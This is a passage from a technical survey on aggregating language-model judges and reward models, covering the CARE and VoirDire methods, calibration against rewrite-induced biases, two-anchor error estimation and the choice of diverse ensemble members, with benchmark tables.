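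Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 language-model judges of up to 14 billion parameters. On six data sets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error every time, for example 0.62 on UltraFeedback against 0.69 for the plain mean. On six data sets with two possible answers, the accuracies were:

| Data set | Majority vote | Mean | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
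| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-SVD did worse than a simple majority vote on three of the six, and on SHP it did only slightly better than guessing. Without labels, a developer could not have known which version to trust.

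They also gave the judges empty answers, such as the phrase "Thought process:" alone, which judges often mistake for the start of a correct solution. The majority accepted that phrase in 67.4% of cases and CARE-Tensor in none, but CARE-Tensor still accepted other empty answers up to 49.6% of the time. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five judges, CARE-SVD picked one fewer correct answer than the mean, again too small a difference to rank the two methods.

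### Rewriting responses to measure a bias

A direct way to learn how judges react to lists is to turn prose into lists and score both versions. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) bases its combination rule on such experiments. A language model or a simple program alters one feature of a response, for example by adding markup, cutting repetition or swapping the order of two candidate answers, while trying to keep the quality the same. Automatic checks discard rewrites that visibly change the quality. The same judges then score both versions.

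For every pair of judges, VoirDire multiplies the changes in their two scores and averages the products over all the rewrites. Call the resulting matrix G. Its strongest direction, with strength λ, is the combination of score changes that the rewrites cause most. VoirDire first calibrates each response's list of scores x by

calibrated x = x − α × Gx/λ,

where α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, this removes the strongest direction completely and weaker ones in part. VoirDire then chooses weights for the calibrated scores that maximize

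variance of the combined score over responses / (average squared change under rewriting + ρ × sum of squared weights),

where the constant ρ discourages extreme weights. The numerator stops the method from choosing a score that never changes, which would be perfectly unbiased and useless.

Weighting the models can remove a bias they share. For example, if two models respond equally to quality, but a list in the response adds 4.5 to the first model's score and 1.5 to the second's, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 cancel the bonus exactly and keep the full quality signal. These weights also increase noise. If the models have independent errors of equal variance, the combined error variance is 2.5 times that of one model, compared with 0.5 times for the plain mean.

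When the models have identical biases, the method fails. In the original invented case, turning prose into a list raises all three scores by 4.5, and a rise in quality also moves all three equally. Calibration with α at 1 then subtracts the mean of the three scores from each of them. A's scores of 5, 1 and 3 become 2, −2 and 0, which removes the information about quality along with the bias. The developer could still use the rewriting experiment to subtract 4.5 directly from every list's scores, though training might then exploit a different bias.

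Shin and Sala compared VoirDire with other rules on 12 data sets, using 32 rewritten responses for each kind of change. VoirDire did best on 11. On the six data sets with numerical ratings, it reduced the error by an average of 7.4% compared with the strongest rival on each. The accuracies on the other six were:

| Data set | Mean | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
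| RewardBench 2 | 59.6% | 57.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 51.7% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 61.0% |
| MT-Bench | 61.3% | 59.4% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| LIAR2 | 66.5% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| CivilComments | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 73.9% |

Calibrated scores are not a general replacement for the originals. When Shin and Sala passed them to other rules, the results ranged from a large improvement to a collapse. These are average errors on two of the data sets, so lower is better:

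| Rule | Yelp, original scores | Yelp, calibrated | Review-5K, original scores | Review-5K, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.02 | 1.40 | 2.58 | 2.41 |
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.61 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| CARE-SVD | 0.69 | 7.10 | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| Principal component | 1.05 | 0.51 | 2.10 | 1.85 |
| VoirDire's weights | 1.03 | 0.51 | 2.11 | 1.86 |

The principal component weights the judges by the direction in which their scores vary most. On Yelp, calibration halved this rule's error but made every simpler rule worse. On Review-5K, where judges rate research papers, calibration helped every rule, and the calibrated mean beat VoirDire. On three of the 12 data sets, tuning set α to zero, so all of VoirDire's gain there came from the weights.

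VoirDire also depends on labels more than its description suggests. Making the rewrites requires none, but Shin and Sala used human labels for 10% or 15% of each data set to choose from 12 to 53 candidate kinds of rewrite and to tune the constants. The choice of rewrites matters a great deal, since leaving out one of the four kinds selected for RewardBench 2 lowered the score by up to 15 percentage points. The plain mean was not tuned on labels, so part of VoirDire's lead may come from the labels rather than from the rewrites.

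VoirDire is also vulnerable to rewrites that accidentally change an answer's quality. If shortening an answer removes a necessary warning, a good judge should lower the answer's score, but VoirDire treats that drop as bias and suppresses it. Shin and Sala's simulations show that more rewrites cannot correct this error.

In a direct test, decorative formatting changed the judges' mean score by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and made-up references changed it by 0.33. VoirDire reduced these changes to 0.30 and 0.23, so more than half of each bias remained. Calibrating on related rewrites, such as icons instead of the original decorations, kept at least 60% of the improvement. This suggests that developers don't have to anticipate every variant of a bias, but they do have to suspect a similar one.

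### Checking against outside measurements

To measure a shared error that nobody suspects, developers need evidence about quality from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab call such evidence an anchor. It can be a human rating, a reward model outside the ensemble, or a program that checks a mathematical answer.

Most anchors also contain errors. Suppose an anchor's value for a response is the response's quality plus an error η with variance τ². Subtracting the anchor's value from the ensemble's mean score leaves ē − η, where ē is the models' mean error. If the two errors are independent, this difference has variance v + τ², where v is the variance of ē, which the developer wants to know. The anchor's noise therefore raises the measured variance just as an error shared by all the models would.

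A second anchor solves this problem if its error η₂ is independent of the first anchor's error η₁ and of the models' errors. The developer multiplies the two differences and averages the products:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = average of (ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂) = v.

The last three terms average to zero because the errors are independent. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with a single anchor whose noise variance was 1, and 0.623 with two such anchors.

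The method fails when the anchors share the ensemble's bias. If both anchors also add 4.5 points to every list, the bonus cancels out of both differences, and the estimate shows no shared error. Two human annotators who like confident wording would hide that bias in the same way. Anchors that work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a human rating, are safer than two similar language models.

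Real anchors can disagree badly. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite responses. Checking programs also have limits. On one set of programming problems, the language model wrote no working solution, so every response failed the tests and the results could not be used to separate better responses from worse ones.

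### What a guarantee would cost

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee. For each prompt they took two responses and subtracted one response's values from the other's, which removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt. Half the average product of these differences estimates v. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true variance is no larger than

estimate + C₁C₂ × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

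where m is the number of pairs and C₁ and C₂ are the largest differences that the scales allow. With scores from 0 to 1, both are 2.

They used 80 pairs of mathematics answers, with a program that checks the final answer as one anchor and a Llama-based reward model as the other. The median estimate was 0.017. For δ = 0.025, the added term is 4 × √(3.69/160), or about 0.61, which is 36 times the median estimate. The resulting limit on lost quality was 1 for all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and number of responses. The guarantee was correct but uninformative, because 1 is the largest loss possible on that scale.

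The added term shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. The term is large because the formula assumes nothing about the errors except their range and has to allow for rare, extreme ones. Optimization selects for those same errors, so a less conservative formula would need fewer labels but would ignore the main danger.

Confirming one suspected bias takes far fewer ratings. Suppose people rate the prose and list versions of the same answers, and the ensemble's bonus for lists exceeds theirs by 4.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With ratings for 36 answers, the standard error of that average would be 0.5. The answers should include some that the language model wrote after training.

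### Choosing the members

A developer can also reduce the shared part of the error by choosing different models. Take one model with an error variance of 1 and consider three possible partners:

| Second model | Its error variance | Correlation with the first | Variance of the plain mean | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, similar errors | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
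| Weaker, independent errors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Much weaker, independent errors | 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The somewhat weaker model with independent errors is a better partner than the equally good one with similar errors. But adding the much weaker model makes the plain mean worse than the first model alone. Adding a second model to a plain mean helps only if its error variance plus twice the covariance is less than three times the first model's error variance. With the right weights, even the much weaker model helps, but finding those weights requires labelled data.

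Turkmen and colleagues tested this trade-off with 12 language models that judged whether proposed answers to medical questions were correct. They proved that if errors are independent, the best ensemble of a given size contains the most accurate models. Their method, which allows for dependent errors, repeatedly adds the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answer beyond what the models already chosen provide.

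With five models, the information-based method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Selecting by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models first, and their errors were strongly correlated. The information-based method chose two OpenAI models and then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with accuracies between 73% and 83%. A third method, which penalized any overlap between the models' answers, chose models with accuracies of 66.0% and 66.8% in its second and third steps, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. So choosing diverse models worked better than choosing the most accurate ones, but only when the method didn't add weak models for the sake of diversity.

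The gain of 0.7 points required labels for about 6,700 questions. The method learns the best verdict for each pattern of answers, so the number of labels also limits how many models it can use. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, most of them rare, and using all 12 did worse than using the best five.

There is less evidence on how the choice of members affects an ensemble of reward models. Adding a third model, trained only on text, to the image-and-text ensemble raised the text score from 80.7 to 82.7 and left the image score unchanged. The new model specialized in text, so the gain may have come from its strength there or from its making different errors than the other members. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining seeds isolates the effect of diversity better, because it changed little else about the members.

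Reward models from different families can also be less independent than they seem. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.1 effective votes for each of two pairs of reward models built on DeBERTa, and about 1.5 for four models from three families. They measured errors against a single held-out reward model, whose own noise probably made the errors look more alike than they were.

The objection that weak members can do more harm than good is strongest for small judges. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 language models of up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Rating responses, ranking all four at once and comparing them in pairs gave average accuracies of 17.3%, 21.0% and 19.7%. The paper's own method averaged 34.5%. It has the model guess the prompt from the response, then measures how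 many words the guess shares with the real prompt. Although the four methods are diverse, an equal vote would give three of the four votes to methods that do worse than guessing.

Even so, a weak method can be better on a particular kind of task. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ranking all four responses at once scored higher than guessing the prompt on mathematics (29.8% to 25.8%) but lower on staying on topic (38.1% to 64.1%). A developer with labels for each kind of task could count the ranking method's vote only on mathematics.
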